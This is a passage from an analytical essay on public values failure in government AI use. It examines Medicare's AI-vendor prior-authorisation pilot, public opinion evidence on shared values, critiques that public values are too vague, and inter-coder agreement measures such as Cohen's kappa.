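| State and company | Complaint from CMS | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
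| Arizona, Zyter | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It had joined late, and the faults were technical |
| Washington, Virtix Health | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None released |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Its online portal missed its opening date and then an extended deadline | None released |

In April, hospitals in Washington told their state association that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Only 16 hospitals answered, and a senator who opposes the pilot published the results, but the delays the hospitals describe are consistent with the letters.

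The denial figures are harder to interpret. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved, according to records the EFF obtained. In Texas, 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after human review, compared with 92 per cent in Medicare Advantage nationally. These percentages come from a Washington Post analysis that the AASM, the professional body for sleep medicine, cites from the EFF's complaint. A lower approval rate is to be expected, because CMS chose services that it suspected doctors were overusing. The increase after human review is more worrying, because it suggests that many of the first decisions were wrong or that the paperwork was incomplete.

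The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, using health records from the two years before the launch and the six months after it. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives the results:

| Service | Change, January to March | Change, April to June | Change over six months |
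|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | Down 21% | Down 9% | Down 15% |
| Other services in the pilot | Down 21% | Down 18% | Down about 20% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but left out | Not reported | Not reported | No significant change |

The last row is good evidence that the pilot caused the drop, because a general decline in medical care in those states would have reduced the use of these services too. In the raw figures from Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, injections fell by 7 per cent in the pilot states and rose by 14 per cent elsewhere, so most of the gap came from growth outside the pilot states.

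The study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, which Neprash calls the "key question." The shrinking effect on injections is a small clue. If the companies were only preventing useless injections, the drop should have lasted. Instead, more patients got injections once doctors had learned the process and the companies had fixed their early faults, which suggests that some of the first drop was delay. Barnett, a doctor, wonders whether the extra work is worthwhile if it barely changes who gets care.

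### The case for the pilot

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. CMS argues that this encourages treatments with little or no benefit, which cost patients money and expose them to risks such as infection. A patient who has an unnecessary operation on an arthritic knee, for example, still has to recover from it. CMS also cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste.

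Prior authorisation has worked in Medicare before. *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025), the official notice of the pilot, cites an earlier scheme for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys. The notice reports lower spending on services that needed approval and, in the ambulance scheme, no harm to quality of care or access to it. This is fair evidence that prior authorisation can save money safely, but it is weaker evidence about the new pilot, because Medicare's regular contractors handled the earlier requests and CMS did not pay them a share of the savings.

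Medicare may also have simpler ways to save money. Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that on the day the pilot began, CMS separately introduced a flat-rate payment for skin substitutes. These expensive dressings for wounds that heal badly were one of the pilot's main targets. A lower price makes overuse less profitable without anyone having to judge individual patients.

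### Is it an imperfect monopoly?

Diagnosing an imperfect monopoly takes four steps, and the evidence settles only the first two.

| Step | Answer for the pilot | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What is the public value? | Medicare pays for necessary care that its rules cover | Established |
| Who performs the function? | Private companies decide whether a request meets the rules | Established |
| Does the public interest reserve this function to government? | People disagree | A question of values |
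| Do people go without what the value requires? | Some waited too long; nobody knows how many lost necessary care | Partly open |

The second answer comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Senators had asked it whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The health department replied that the notice was only guidance, that taking part was voluntary and that coverage rules had not changed. In May, GAO rejected these arguments in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). It found that only the companies, not the doctors, had volunteered, that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, and that this change could affect which claims Medicare pays.

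Private companies already had this authority before the pilot, which weakens the case for an imperfect monopoly. Medicare has long used private insurers as regional contractors to review and pay claims. If only the government should apply coverage rules to patients, the failure is decades old and has nothing to do with AI. Otherwise, the pilot does not meet the criterion on a strict reading.

The pilot did change two things. The regional contractors review fewer than 1 per cent of claims by hand, whereas the new companies review every request or bill for the chosen services. CMS also pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing by refusing, while the new companies earn more when they refuse. Most people probably object to that incentive rather than to a private company reading the file.

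One could therefore define the reserved function more narrowly, as a decision by someone with no stake in the answer. The regional contractors would meet this definition, but the new companies would not. Bozeman and Sarewitz's discussion of clinical trials offers some support for it, citing an analysis in which only 5 per cent of company-sponsored studies of cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors. Few people suspected fraud, but money can influence even an honest reviewer's judgement. A licensed clinician is therefore an incomplete safeguard if her employer profits from refusals.

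But this narrower definition changes the criterion, which concerns who provides something, not how they are paid. It is also awkward because a doctor paid per injection has a stake in the coverage decision too. A defender could say the pilot balances one interest against the other.

Considering possible repairs is a better way to diagnose the problem. If CMS paid the companies for each review regardless of the result, most of the danger would disappear even though private companies still did the work. The danger would remain if CMS hired its own reviewers and gave them a bonus for each refusal, even though this would restore the government's monopoly. This suggests that the payment rule is a failure driver and that "imperfect monopoly" is the wrong name for the problem. Indiana's welfare contract supports the same conclusion, since state officials there kept the final decision on eligibility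 and families still lost their benefits.

The fourth step could still lead to a diagnosis under another criterion. If audits showed that many patients had lost necessary care, the companies' share of the savings could count as benefit hoarding, subject to that criterion's three tests. On the evidence so far, the pilot has a misaligned incentive and documented delays, but it is not a proven public values failure.

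Congress may settle the matter first. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would end the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary law that now funds it expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats, who have led opposition to the pilot, take control of Congress in January.

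### When there is only one vendor

Ohio's missing portal is a small example of how governments come to depend on a few AI vendors. Innovaccer was due to open the portal on 5 January. CMS extended the deadline to 5 February, and on 20 February it complained that the company had missed that date too. CMS demanded a plan to correct the problem and threatened to withhold payment.

A doctor in Columbus could send her request through the regional contractor, which would forward it to Innovaccer, or treat the patient and risk a refusal from Innovaccer afterwards. She could not take the request to another company that was ready. Doctors who filled in a feedback form in March complained of long waits and poor communication. The threat to withhold the company's payment gave it a reason to hurry, but did not produce a decision for anyone in Ohio.

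The Ohio case only partly meets the criterion for scarcity of providers. Five other companies were doing the same work in other states. The shortage in Ohio was temporary, and CMS had created it by assigning one company to each state. Landsat, the satellite programme that nearly ended for lack of a provider, was a much closer fit. But the Ohio case shows that before an agency signs a contract, it should check who would do the work if the vendor could not, and how soon they could start. The regional contractors were an obvious fallback because they already knew the rules, and CMS could have let them decide Ohio's requests until the portal opened.

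The risk would be greater if the companies in all six states relied on the same underlying AI model, because a fault or a price rise would then affect every state at once. Six contracts would then provide much less protection than they appear to. CMS could check by asking each company which models it uses.

### What accountability and transparency would flag

An assessor using a list of principles would have found many problems with the pilot. The OECD's fuller wording of the transparency principle requires that people harmed by a decision have the information to challenge it. Zyter's unsent letters and Virtix's blank ones plainly fail that test, and none of the questions about imperfect monopolies would have led an analyst to read the letters. The secrecy around the algorithms, which the EFF had to go to court to reduce, also fails the test.

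The result for accountability is more mixed. Responsibilities are clear. CMS supervises the companies, wrote to them within weeks and can stop paying them, and Genzeon accepted the blame for its backlog. An assessor might rate this well but would fault CMS, as the GAO did, for not submitting the pilot to Congress.

Both principles are weaker on the payment rule, because CMS published it and is responsible for it. A programme could explain every refusal, disclose its algorithms and name the person in charge, and still pay companies to refuse. The imperfect monopoly criterion does not quite fit, but it does better here because an analyst who asks who has taken over a public function will soon ask how they are paid. Neither tool was needed to spot the incentive, since the American Medical Association warned CMS about it on 16 July 2025, two weeks after the official notice and more than five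 months before the pilot began.

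## Whose values count: the evidence on public agreement

The diagnosis of the Medicare pilot stalled because people's values differ on whether private companies should decide what Medicare pays for. Every other diagnosis also assumes that the public shares some value. If the public does not share it, an analyst who reports a public values failure is only reporting an opinion.

### What Americans endorse

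The most direct evidence comes from a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, which Bozeman (2019), in *Public values*, used to separate "consensus" values from "contested" ones. John P. Nelson's essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives the level of support for ten values:

| Support | Values |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | Free speech, religious freedom, gender equality, equal civil rights, physical liberty, physical safety |
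| Over 80% | Protection of minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity, privacy |

These figures are high for a country so divided by party, and Gallup has found similar agreement on other matters. Jones and Maese report in *Americans Show Consensus on Many Democracy-Related Matters* that 83 per cent of Americans reject political violence and 84 per cent think the country benefits from a mix of cultures.

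None of Nelson's ten figures covers the value at stake in most of the welfare cases, which is that people who cannot earn a living should still have food and a home. Nelson includes freedom from want among a society's fundamental aspirations but gives no figure for it.

The survey may also have left out people without jobs and residents without citizenship, two groups that welfare software is often used to assess. *A Citizen Conceptualization of Publicness*, a conference paper by Bozeman and Molina that seems to use the same survey, describes the respondents as citizens working in organisations of every sector. Still, Bozeman asked ordinary citizens. Most research in this field has concentrated on politicians and administrators, according to *Creating public value in regional policy* (2022).

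### From a word to a case

Bozeman also gave people short scenarios in which they had to apply the values to a decision. They agreed widely on a handful of values but responded inconsistently to the scenarios.

Free speech is a well-documented example of this gap. More than 90 per cent of the 4,366 people in a 2021 American survey called it very or extremely important, according to *Introduction to freedom of expression in an age of social media*. In June 2024, researchers asked 1,000 Americans the same questions that pollsters had put to 3,500 in November 1939. In both years, the vast majority agreed that democracy requires free speech, but only about half thought anybody should be allowed to speak on any subject at any time, according to the researchers' article on Brewminate. When the Institute for Governance and Civics (2025) at Florida State University asked whether speech should sometimes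 be restricted when it conflicts with inclusivity, 37 per cent agreed and 43 per cent disagreed.

Free speech has lasted as a public value for 85 years, as the theory of public values would predict, but so has the disagreement about its limits. Bozeman and Crow hold in *Public Values Leadership* that nearly everyone agrees on core public values and that there is less agreement on how to achieve them. Free speech does not quite fit this account, because people who disagree about banning certain speakers disagree about what the value protects, not just how to achieve it.

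Suppose 95 per cent of residents agree that eligible tenants should get their rent money. But when they are asked whether the office may hold back a payment for two weeks while it checks a suspicious claim, half say yes because they worry about fraud, and half say no because they worry about evictions. An analyst can't use the 95 per cent agreement to condemn the two-week hold, though she can use it to condemn an office that keeps the money after a tenant has proved their claim, because neither half would defend that.

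So agreement on a value is enough for a diagnosis if the deployment fails on every common view of what the value requires. Some of the earlier cases meet this condition better than others:

| Case | Value | Does disagreement about the value affect the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The state should collect only what people owe | Hardly, because few people would defend collecting false debts |
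| Michigan's fraud penalties | People should be able to answer an accusation before the state punishes them | Hardly |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city should treat groups equally | Yes, because different measures of fairness favoured different groups |
| Uber's dynamic pay | Work should pay enough to live on | Yes, because people disagree about whether the company or the state should make up a shortfall |

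### An experiment on AI in child welfare and the courts

Few researchers have tested how the public reacts when AI puts a public value at risk. In the leading experiment, Schiff and colleagues recruited 1,460 American adults in June 2019 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of eight short descriptions of a local agency that relied on a predictive algorithm.

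The vignettes combined two settings with four conditions. In one, a child welfare department used the algorithm to judge a child's risk of abuse or neglect. In the other, a court used it to judge whether a detainee would miss their trial, and so whether to release them without bail. A control version of each story mentioned no failure. The other three versions described a biased algorithm, an algorithm opaque even to the officials relying on it, or a loss of human responsiveness, meaning empathy and flexibility. Between 176 and 190 people read each vignette.

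Participants then rated their feelings about the government's use of the algorithm, their trust in its decisions and its effect on the quality of services, each on a scale from −10 to 10. They also rated how far they expected it to affect them personally, on a seven-point scale. The researchers combined the two settings and estimated how much each failure changed the ratings compared with the control version, after adjusting for nine characteristics such as age, income and political affiliation:

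| Failure in the vignette | Feelings | Trust | Quality | Personal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50* | −1.33* | −1.58* | −0.26* |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09* | −0.84* | −1.05* | −0.14 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78* | −0.41 | −0.73 | −0.17 |

An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. The largest effect, of bias on expected quality, is about a third of a standard deviation, which is moderate given that people had read only a few sentences about an imaginary agency. The effect also did not depend on people expecting to be harmed themselves, which Schiff and colleagues consider a sign that the values are public.

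The paper ranks fairness first, transparency second and human responsiveness third, and describes the differences as clear and consistent. The gap between fairness and human responsiveness is fairly convincing, but chance could easily produce the gap between fairness and transparency. On feelings, that gap is only 0.42 points, and the standard error of a difference between two groups of this size is about 0.38. The low score for human responsiveness is also uncertain. Its effect on feelings could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.5 points, which is as large as the estimate for bias.

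Schiff and colleagues expected people to worry more about children than about detainees, and expected conservatives to worry less than liberals about failures in the courts. They found no significant difference in either case. Conservatives viewed the algorithms more favourably in almost every condition, including the control, but a failure lowered both groups' ratings by a similar amount, and both ranked the three values in the same order. This is some evidence that public values are shared across parties, but splitting the sample left fewer people in each comparison, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

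The sample was also not representative, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger, more liberal and more often male than other Americans, although earlier research found that the liberals and conservatives among them resemble those elsewhere. Each vignette described a single failure, while a real system may have several, or only a mild one. Participants also didn't have to choose between values, for example by accepting an opaque algorithm because it protected more children. The ranking therefore shows which failures bother people most, which may not be the ones they would give up the most to prevent.

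An average reaction is also different from a consensus. Ratings would fall by 1.5 points on average whether everybody marked the government down by 1.5 or half the people marked it down by 3 and the rest left their ratings unchanged. Schiff and colleagues note that most of the variation in attitudes lay within political groups, so there was a lot of disagreement that the averages don't show.

For a comparison with principle lists, the choice of values matters more than any of these limits. Schiff and colleagues took fairness, transparency and responsiveness from academic literature, media coverage and a study of AI ethics documents. They describe the work as a test of public values failure, which it is in Bozeman's broad sense. But participants did not read about any of the seven criteria, such as benefit hoarding or a short time horizon. The results show that two of the most common principles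 on the lists matter to the public, so they support the lists at least as much as they support Bozeman's approach.

A similar experiment could test the criteria. Some participants could read that a contractor earns a flat fee for reviewing medical claims, while others read that it keeps a share of the savings from each claim it refuses. If the second group reacted much more strongly, that would be evidence that the public cares about who gains as well as about bias and secrecy.

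No direct replication of the ranking seems to have appeared. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, ran a larger experiment on policing, with 4,200 people, but it varied features of the institution, such as how local the agency was, so it does not test the earlier ranking. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated a different experiment, on whether transparency makes automated decisions seem more trustworthy. The ranking thus rests on one online sample from 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

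### Majorities and plural publics

Schiff and colleagues call public opinion arguably the most important judge of whether a public values failure has occurred. One objection is that a majority can endorse a wrong. For example, the Robodebt debts would still have been false if most Australians had supported the scheme in 2016.

In Bozeman's survey, more than 90 per cent of respondents supported equal access to civil rights, and more than 80 per cent supported protecting minority interests. An analyst can therefore hold a majority to values it has already endorsed, as judges do when they strike down a popular law under a constitution. But this protects only people the majority considers entitled to those rights. For a minority that society has agreed to exclude, the human rights on many lists of principles are a better standard, because they do not depend on local approval.

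A deeper objection is that there may be no single public that can agree. Mark Prebble's *Is "We" Singular?* criticises the idea of a "public as a whole" that judges value and is distinct from its members. Prebble is criticising Mark Moore's theory of public value, not Bozeman's public values, but Bozeman also has to get from individual opinions to a society's values.

Moore accepts that this is difficult, and mentions mathematical theorems showing that people with different views cannot reach a stable, consistent position that satisfies them all. A small example shows the problem. Three residents all want the rent-support office to be fast, accurate and respectful of privacy, but they rank these aims differently:

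| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Speed | Accuracy | Privacy |
| Ben | Accuracy | Privacy | Speed |
| Cara | Privacy | Speed | Accuracy |

A majority prefers speed to accuracy, a majority prefers accuracy to privacy, and a majority prefers privacy to speed. All three residents would support all three values in a survey, but as a group they have no consistent order of priority. The lack of an order matters if the office has to sacrifice privacy to gain speed, but not if the software is slow, wrong and intrusive, since all three residents would then object.

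Prebble later went further, arguing that nobody can know whether a government action will add to public value. Hafer (2025) reviews the resulting debate in *Action Without Certainty*. Prebble requires a justification for using public authority that no one could reasonably reject, and he thinks no claim about public value can meet that standard. He imagines a society of two well-meaning people who both believe in fairness, freedom and careful spending but still disagree about how to apply these ideas and which of them should govern. He advises humility, discussion and compromise.

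Moore replied that the standard was impossibly strict and that fair democratic procedures can justify a decision without certainty. In *Public Value is Knowable, Public Value Creation is Not*, Meynhardt (2021) argued that people can know the result of creating public value even though they cannot know how it will evolve. That distinction suits diagnosis, which mostly examines results. Prebble's standard is also meant for the use of state power, and an analyst who concludes that Robodebt wronged people is not coercing anyone. A minister who uses the analyst's conclusion to seize a contractor's profits would need a stronger justification.

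### Power and the bypassing of politics

The critics most worried about democracy think that talk of shared values can hide conflict. Dahl and Soss (2014), in *Neoliberalism for the Common Good?*, criticise "public value governance", the movement to organise public management around the pursuit of public value. They argue that its models borrow so much from markets that they may strengthen the market thinking the movement opposes, and that its leading works avoid basic questions about power and conflict.

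The first charge applies only loosely to Bozeman's criteria. He modeled them on market failure, but he meant his grid to show that an efficient market can still fail people. The second charge is more serious, because an analyst can trace Michigan's fraud penalties to the account that collected them without asking why unemployed workers had so little influence over the legislators who wrote the penalty into law. Bozeman's criterion on articulating values partly covers that question, since one of its standard examples is campaign finance, but an analyst who has already found benefit hoarding may see no need to apply it.

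Feldman (2014), in *Public Value Governance or Real Democracy*, draws on his eighteen years in the New York State Assembly to support Dahl and Soss. But he thinks they understate the danger that partnerships between public and corporate managers pose to social and economic justice. He also objects to theorists who encourage citizens to deliberate but cast public managers as guardians of the common good. In the rent-support office, the director would be the guardian of the tenants' interests, even though the ministry rewards the director for cutting their payments.

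Jacobs (2014), in *The Contested Politics of Public Value*, is more sympathetic but thinks the field neglects the obstacles to serving the public interest in America. The public holds competing beliefs, wealthy people and business groups have disproportionate influence, and the structure of government favours inaction. If Jacobs is right, neither a failure to provide something nor the passage of a law shows what the public wanted. This is a problem for anyone who looks for public values in legislation.

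### Nelson's case for law and deliberation

Nelson argues in a 2026 essay that every law, regulation and standard contains public values, and that people designing or regulating AI should start from these instead of inventing new principles. The essay traces American regulators of medicines, pollution and road safety to shared dismay at quack remedies, dirty air and traffic deaths. Its AI examples are the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which prohibits spreading explicit images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and a Texas ban on developing AI systems for discriminatory purposes.

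Law has one great advantage over a survey as evidence. People can tell a pollster that they support access to health care without giving anything up, but a legislature that creates a health programme has to raise the money and defend the expense to people who would rather not pay. A law can also be tested by whether it survives several changes of government, which is a test no questionnaire provides.

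But not every law expresses a public value. Michigan's law provided both unemployment insurance and a 400 per cent penalty for fraud, and an analyst needs a reason to treat only the insurance as a public value. One reasonable test is whether the same commitment recurs in constitutions, court decisions and the laws of other places over a long period. The right to answer an accusation easily passes this test, but a penalty more than 25 times the federal requirement does not. The test reduces the influence of any single lobby, though not of interests that have been powerful everywhere for a century.

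Nelson also proposes deliberation, in which citizens learn about a technology, discuss it and take time to work out their priorities and reasons. He expects the resulting positions to be more stable than answers to a poll. He thinks even polarised Americans can find common ground, and cites a Pew Research finding that few support using AI for matchmaking, governing the country or advising people about faith in God. But that finding came from an opinion poll, so it is weak evidence that deliberation produces agreement. A group that discussed the two-week hold on rent payments might become better informed but remain just as divided.

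Even so, deliberation answers part of the democratic objection well. Nelson thinks public values develop through politics, negotiation and persuasion, and does not claim that experts can work out citizens' goals in advance. He wants American states to try different rules for AI and learn from the failures. This leaves room for the conflict that Dahl and Soss want in the open. Deliberation does less to address power, because a forum can give clear advice early without reaching anyone able to act on it, as Amsterdam's welfare recipients discovered.

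A citizens' forum also takes time. An ombudsman with four hundred complaints about stopped rent money cannot wait for one, but she can cite the law that entitles eligible tenants to the payments. A forum would be more useful for questions the law leaves open, such as whether two weeks is too long to hold a payment, and it should include tenants who have had to wait.

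## The objection that public values are too vague

Critics argue that public values are too vague to diagnose anything, because two analysts can share a value, read the same file and still reach different conclusions. An analyst would have a rule to apply if, for example, a forum of tenants decided that two weeks was too long to hold a payment, but most public values come with no such rule. "Vague" can mean several things, though, and a reply to one complaint may not answer another.

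### Four complaints in one word

One complaint is that the key terms have several meanings. For example, whether a company that takes over a public function has created an imperfect monopoly depends heavily on what "public" means. *Public values: core or confusion?* (Beck Jørgensen and Rutgers, 2015) describes two meanings. A value may be public because public bodies pursue it, or because it matters to the public, whoever pursues it.

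Suppose a private credit bureau's scores determine who can rent a flat. In the first sense there is no imperfect monopoly, because scoring tenants was never the government's job. In the second sense, a score that can keep a family out of most of a city's housing may be too important to leave to a company. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the bureau and disagree only because they use the word differently. Bozeman thinks the line between public and private is blurred. He titled a 1987 book *All organizations are public*, but the publisher cut the rest of the title, "and all organizations are private".

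Another complaint is that the criteria have no thresholds. Benefit hoarding requires that some people get less than they should, but Bozeman gives no figure for how much less. Suppose a town sets aside 100 allotments for residents without gardens. If councillors' friends get three of them, that is a petty scandal, but if they get 90, it is benefit hoarding. Everyone may agree on what the term means and still not know where between three and 90 the failure begins.

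People can also disagree about how a criterion applies, even when they agree on its meaning and have all the numbers. Suppose a hospital replaces its interpreters with software that translates 98 per cent of sentences correctly. Under the substitutability criterion, the analyst has to decide whether the software is a satisfactory substitute. Someone who thinks an interpreter's job is only to translate sentences may say yes, but someone who thinks the job includes noticing when a frightened patient has stopped following the doctor will say no, even if accuracy rises to 99 per cent.

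The most serious complaint is that no finding could count against a diagnosis. The criterion on mechanisms for articulating values is especially open to this complaint. An analyst can say that the mechanisms failed if residents protest against a new system, because nobody listened to them, or if residents keep quiet, because they had no way to speak. An analyst who accepts both arguments will find a failure whether or not residents protest.

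### The critics' case

The complaint about refutation goes back at least to 2007, when Rhodes and Wanna, in *The Limits to Public Value*, attacked the idea's usefulness in countries with British-style parliaments. They thought its supporters were unclear about whether they were describing what public managers do or prescribing what they should do. Evidence cannot refute a prescription in the way it can refute a description. Rhodes and Wanna also thought this ambiguity explained the idea's popularity, since "it is all things to all people". Bozeman and Johnson, who quote this remark, reply that a flexible concept lets scholars approach the subject in many ways.

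Rhodes and Wanna also objected on political grounds. They argued that nobody can define the content of public value in advance, and that elected politicians should decide what is good for the public. They didn't want officials to act as "Platonic guardians", like the philosophers who rule in Plato's *Republic*. They were criticizing Mark Moore's advice to managers, so their argument applies less directly to Bozeman, who wants analysts to find values that society already agrees on. But an analyst who chooses which values to include in a mapping has some of the same unelected power.

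Rutgers focuses on what the term means. He cites a review of 397 publications on public values, of which only 87 defined the term, and 27 of those made up their own definition. He calls public values a "pantheon concept", after the Roman temple to all the gods, because people group very different values together without knowing how they relate or whether they can coexist. His own definition, which he admits is perhaps slightly absurd, covers beliefs that matter to a society directly or indirectly, now or in the future, whether one person holds them or everyone does. This is so broad that it seems to include almost any political opinion.

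Rutgers quotes Bozeman as conceding in 2002 that simple tools for analysis are harder to develop because people disagree about public values. In *Public Values Theory*, Bozeman and Fukumoto (2019) later described three problems in their own field: the identification, motivation and instrument problems. They recommended more historical research and long-term studies of values. This work could help identify lasting commitments, but it would not provide a threshold.

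A newer criticism, made by Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues in *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems*, draws on ethnographic studies (close observation of people in their own settings) from five European countries. The paper warns that invoking public values without specifying what they are and how to achieve them can cause practical problems and even produce the opposite of what people intended. It names five such problems: value narrowing, value tickboxing, value pushing, value mismatch and value projection. They arise when people separate values from local circumstances, from those who have to put them into practice, or from other values.

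Two of the earlier cases fit this description. Amsterdam's officials worked hard to equalise one measure of fairness, while the welfare recipients' objection about proportionality went largely unanswered. In the Medicare pilot, human judgement depends on clinicians whose employers earn money from refusals. A lack of definitions was not the main trouble in either case. Amsterdam had defined fairness precisely enough to calculate it to a tenth of a percentage point. Precision may even encourage tickboxing, since an official can tick off a number more easily than an argument.

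Scharlach argues in *Finding the value of values*, a commentary on the article, that the difficulty of specifying values extends beyond public values to many other kinds of value and even to single words. If so, replacing "public values" with "fairness" or "autonomy" does not avoid the problem, and vagueness is a poor reason to prefer a list of principles unless the list proves less vague in use.

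### What the replies answer

Defenders of the criteria can point out that market failure is a useful concept even though it is imprecise too. Economists define an efficient outcome exactly, as one in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Almost every real market would fail by that definition, because almost everything people do affects bystanders a little. An orange front door may annoy the whole street, for example, but few economists would propose taxing it. They have to judge which externalities are big enough to matter, and they argue about whether a town's only cinema is a monopoly or competes with television.

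This is a fair reply to the complaint about thresholds, and it helps with contested applications, but it doesn't help with the other two complaints. Economists largely agree on what efficiency means, so on that point the comparison makes public values look worse. They can also estimate the harm from smoke or a monopolist's prices in money, and someone with better data can show that the estimate is wrong. Bozeman's criteria have no common unit for making or correcting such estimates.

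Another reply is that the framework is meant to structure an argument. Bozeman and Sarewitz present it as an aid to deliberation, and Rutgers, despite his doubts, accepts that it can draw attention to consequences people might otherwise overlook. Alford and O'Flynn (2009), in *Making Sense of Public Value*, defend Moore in a similar way by denying that public value is an absolute standard. A manager may be unable to define what is valuable in general, but can still judge whether one goal is more valuable than another in particular circumstances. An analyst can use the criteria in the same way. She may not know exactly how much protection an unemployed worker deserves, but she can tell that Michigan's workers would have been better protected if the agency had checked each accusation before demanding money.

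Comparisons like this reduce the need for a threshold. The reply also partly answers the complaint about refutation. Evidence can refute the claim that a particular company is hoarding something, even though it cannot refute the benefit hoarding criterion itself, just as a blood test can refute a doctor's diagnosis of measles but not a textbook's list of symptoms. For example, AI companies' use of Wikipedia does not meet the distribution test for hoarding, because people can still read the articles for free.

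This reply's weakness is that the Wikipedia verdict relied on three explicit tests. A determined analyst could probably have found hoarding in Wikipedia too if she had only Bozeman and Sarewitz's looser description of it. A defender also can't call the framework an aid to discussion when critics attack it and a diagnostic tool the rest of the time. If a regulator is going to act on a diagnosis, the analyst has to say beforehand what evidence would change her mind.

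The third reply is that better definitions cannot remove all vagueness. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, make this argument about the safety of AI systems, where they find that the criteria for identifying and diagnosing risks are also unclear and contested. They distinguish two situations that are easy to confuse:

- **Normative uncertainty:** there is a standard, but the system has not yet learned it.
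- **Normative indeterminacy:** there is no earlier standard or consensus to learn.

The rent-support office could face both problems. If it doesn't know whether tenants would rather get bad news by letter or by telephone, it can ask them, and software could learn each tenant's preference. But if no law, court ruling or settled practice determines how suspicious a claim must be before the office may hold the money, the office can't find the right level by collecting more data on tenants, because nobody has set one. Tenants, officials and politicians have to work it out, and a programmer who sets the threshold at 30 per cent has made a political decision for them.

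Dobbe and colleagues use an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang to explain why such decisions are hard. Two very different kinds of option can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, though the choice between them matters a great deal. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may be in this position. Chang was writing about individuals, and Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups, whose members have different interests and unequal power. They conclude that mathematics alone cannot settle these decisions.

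This is the best reply to the complaint about contested applications. If people disagree about what a hospital interpreter is for, a longer definition of "satisfactory substitute" will only make them disagree about another word. The reply also explains why some thresholds are missing. But it is open to abuse, because a careless analyst can always claim that the question had no answer. It also does not justify using "public" in two senses, which a definition can fix.

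None of the three replies addresses the complaint that the term has several meanings, but that complaint is the easiest to deal with because an analyst can state which meaning she is using, as Bozeman did for public values in 2007.

Rutgers thinks another reason to describe failures is that people usually find it easier to agree on what they do not want. Residents who might disagree about what a good benefits office looks like may quickly agree that it should not demand money from people who owe nothing.

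### Measuring the disagreement

If a criterion is too vague to use, people who apply it separately to the same cases should often disagree. Researchers can measure this. Suppose two analysts each read 100 case files and decide, without consulting each other, whether each one shows benefit hoarding:

| | Ben: hoarding | Ben: no hoarding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: hoarding** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
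| **Ana: no hoarding** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 files, which sounds impressive. But each of them says "no hoarding" four times in five, so they would often agree even if they never opened the files. By chance alone, both would say "hoarding" in 4 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2) and "no hoarding" in 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68 per cent in all. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

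kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so Ana and Ben achieved just over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. If each had found hoarding in half the files and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa would have been 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also works with more than two coders, gives almost the same result for Ana and Ben.

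Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, report such figures for a collection of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Two members of the team classified the incidents separately, then settled their differences by discussion. On a random sample of 150, their agreement before the discussion was:

| What they classified | Agreement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The category of harm, such as physical or psychological | 0.73 | Alpha |
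| The failure behind it, such as malicious use or an unreliable system | 0.67 | Alpha |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case when reports could not confirm the harm | 0.58 | Kappa |

Jiao and colleagues cite a convention that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. None of the results reaches 0.80, and the team treats its findings about failures as provisional. Outside coders might well agree less often, since these coders belonged to the team that wrote the codebook.

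The coders agreed slightly more about what had happened to a child than about why. If that pattern holds generally, analysts should find it easier to agree on threats to subsistence, which concern what happens to people, than on short time horizons, which concern how somebody made a decision. This is only a guess, because the gap is small and comes from one study. The coders had the most trouble distinguishing categories without a clear boundary between them, such as improper use and malicious use.

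A security taxonomy seems to have done better. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports that different coders consistently identified similar topics when they classified attacks on AI systems. But its subject is far narrower than public values. An incident counts only if it affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to harm, and security engineers already share these terms. No comparable profession has a shared vocabulary for public values.

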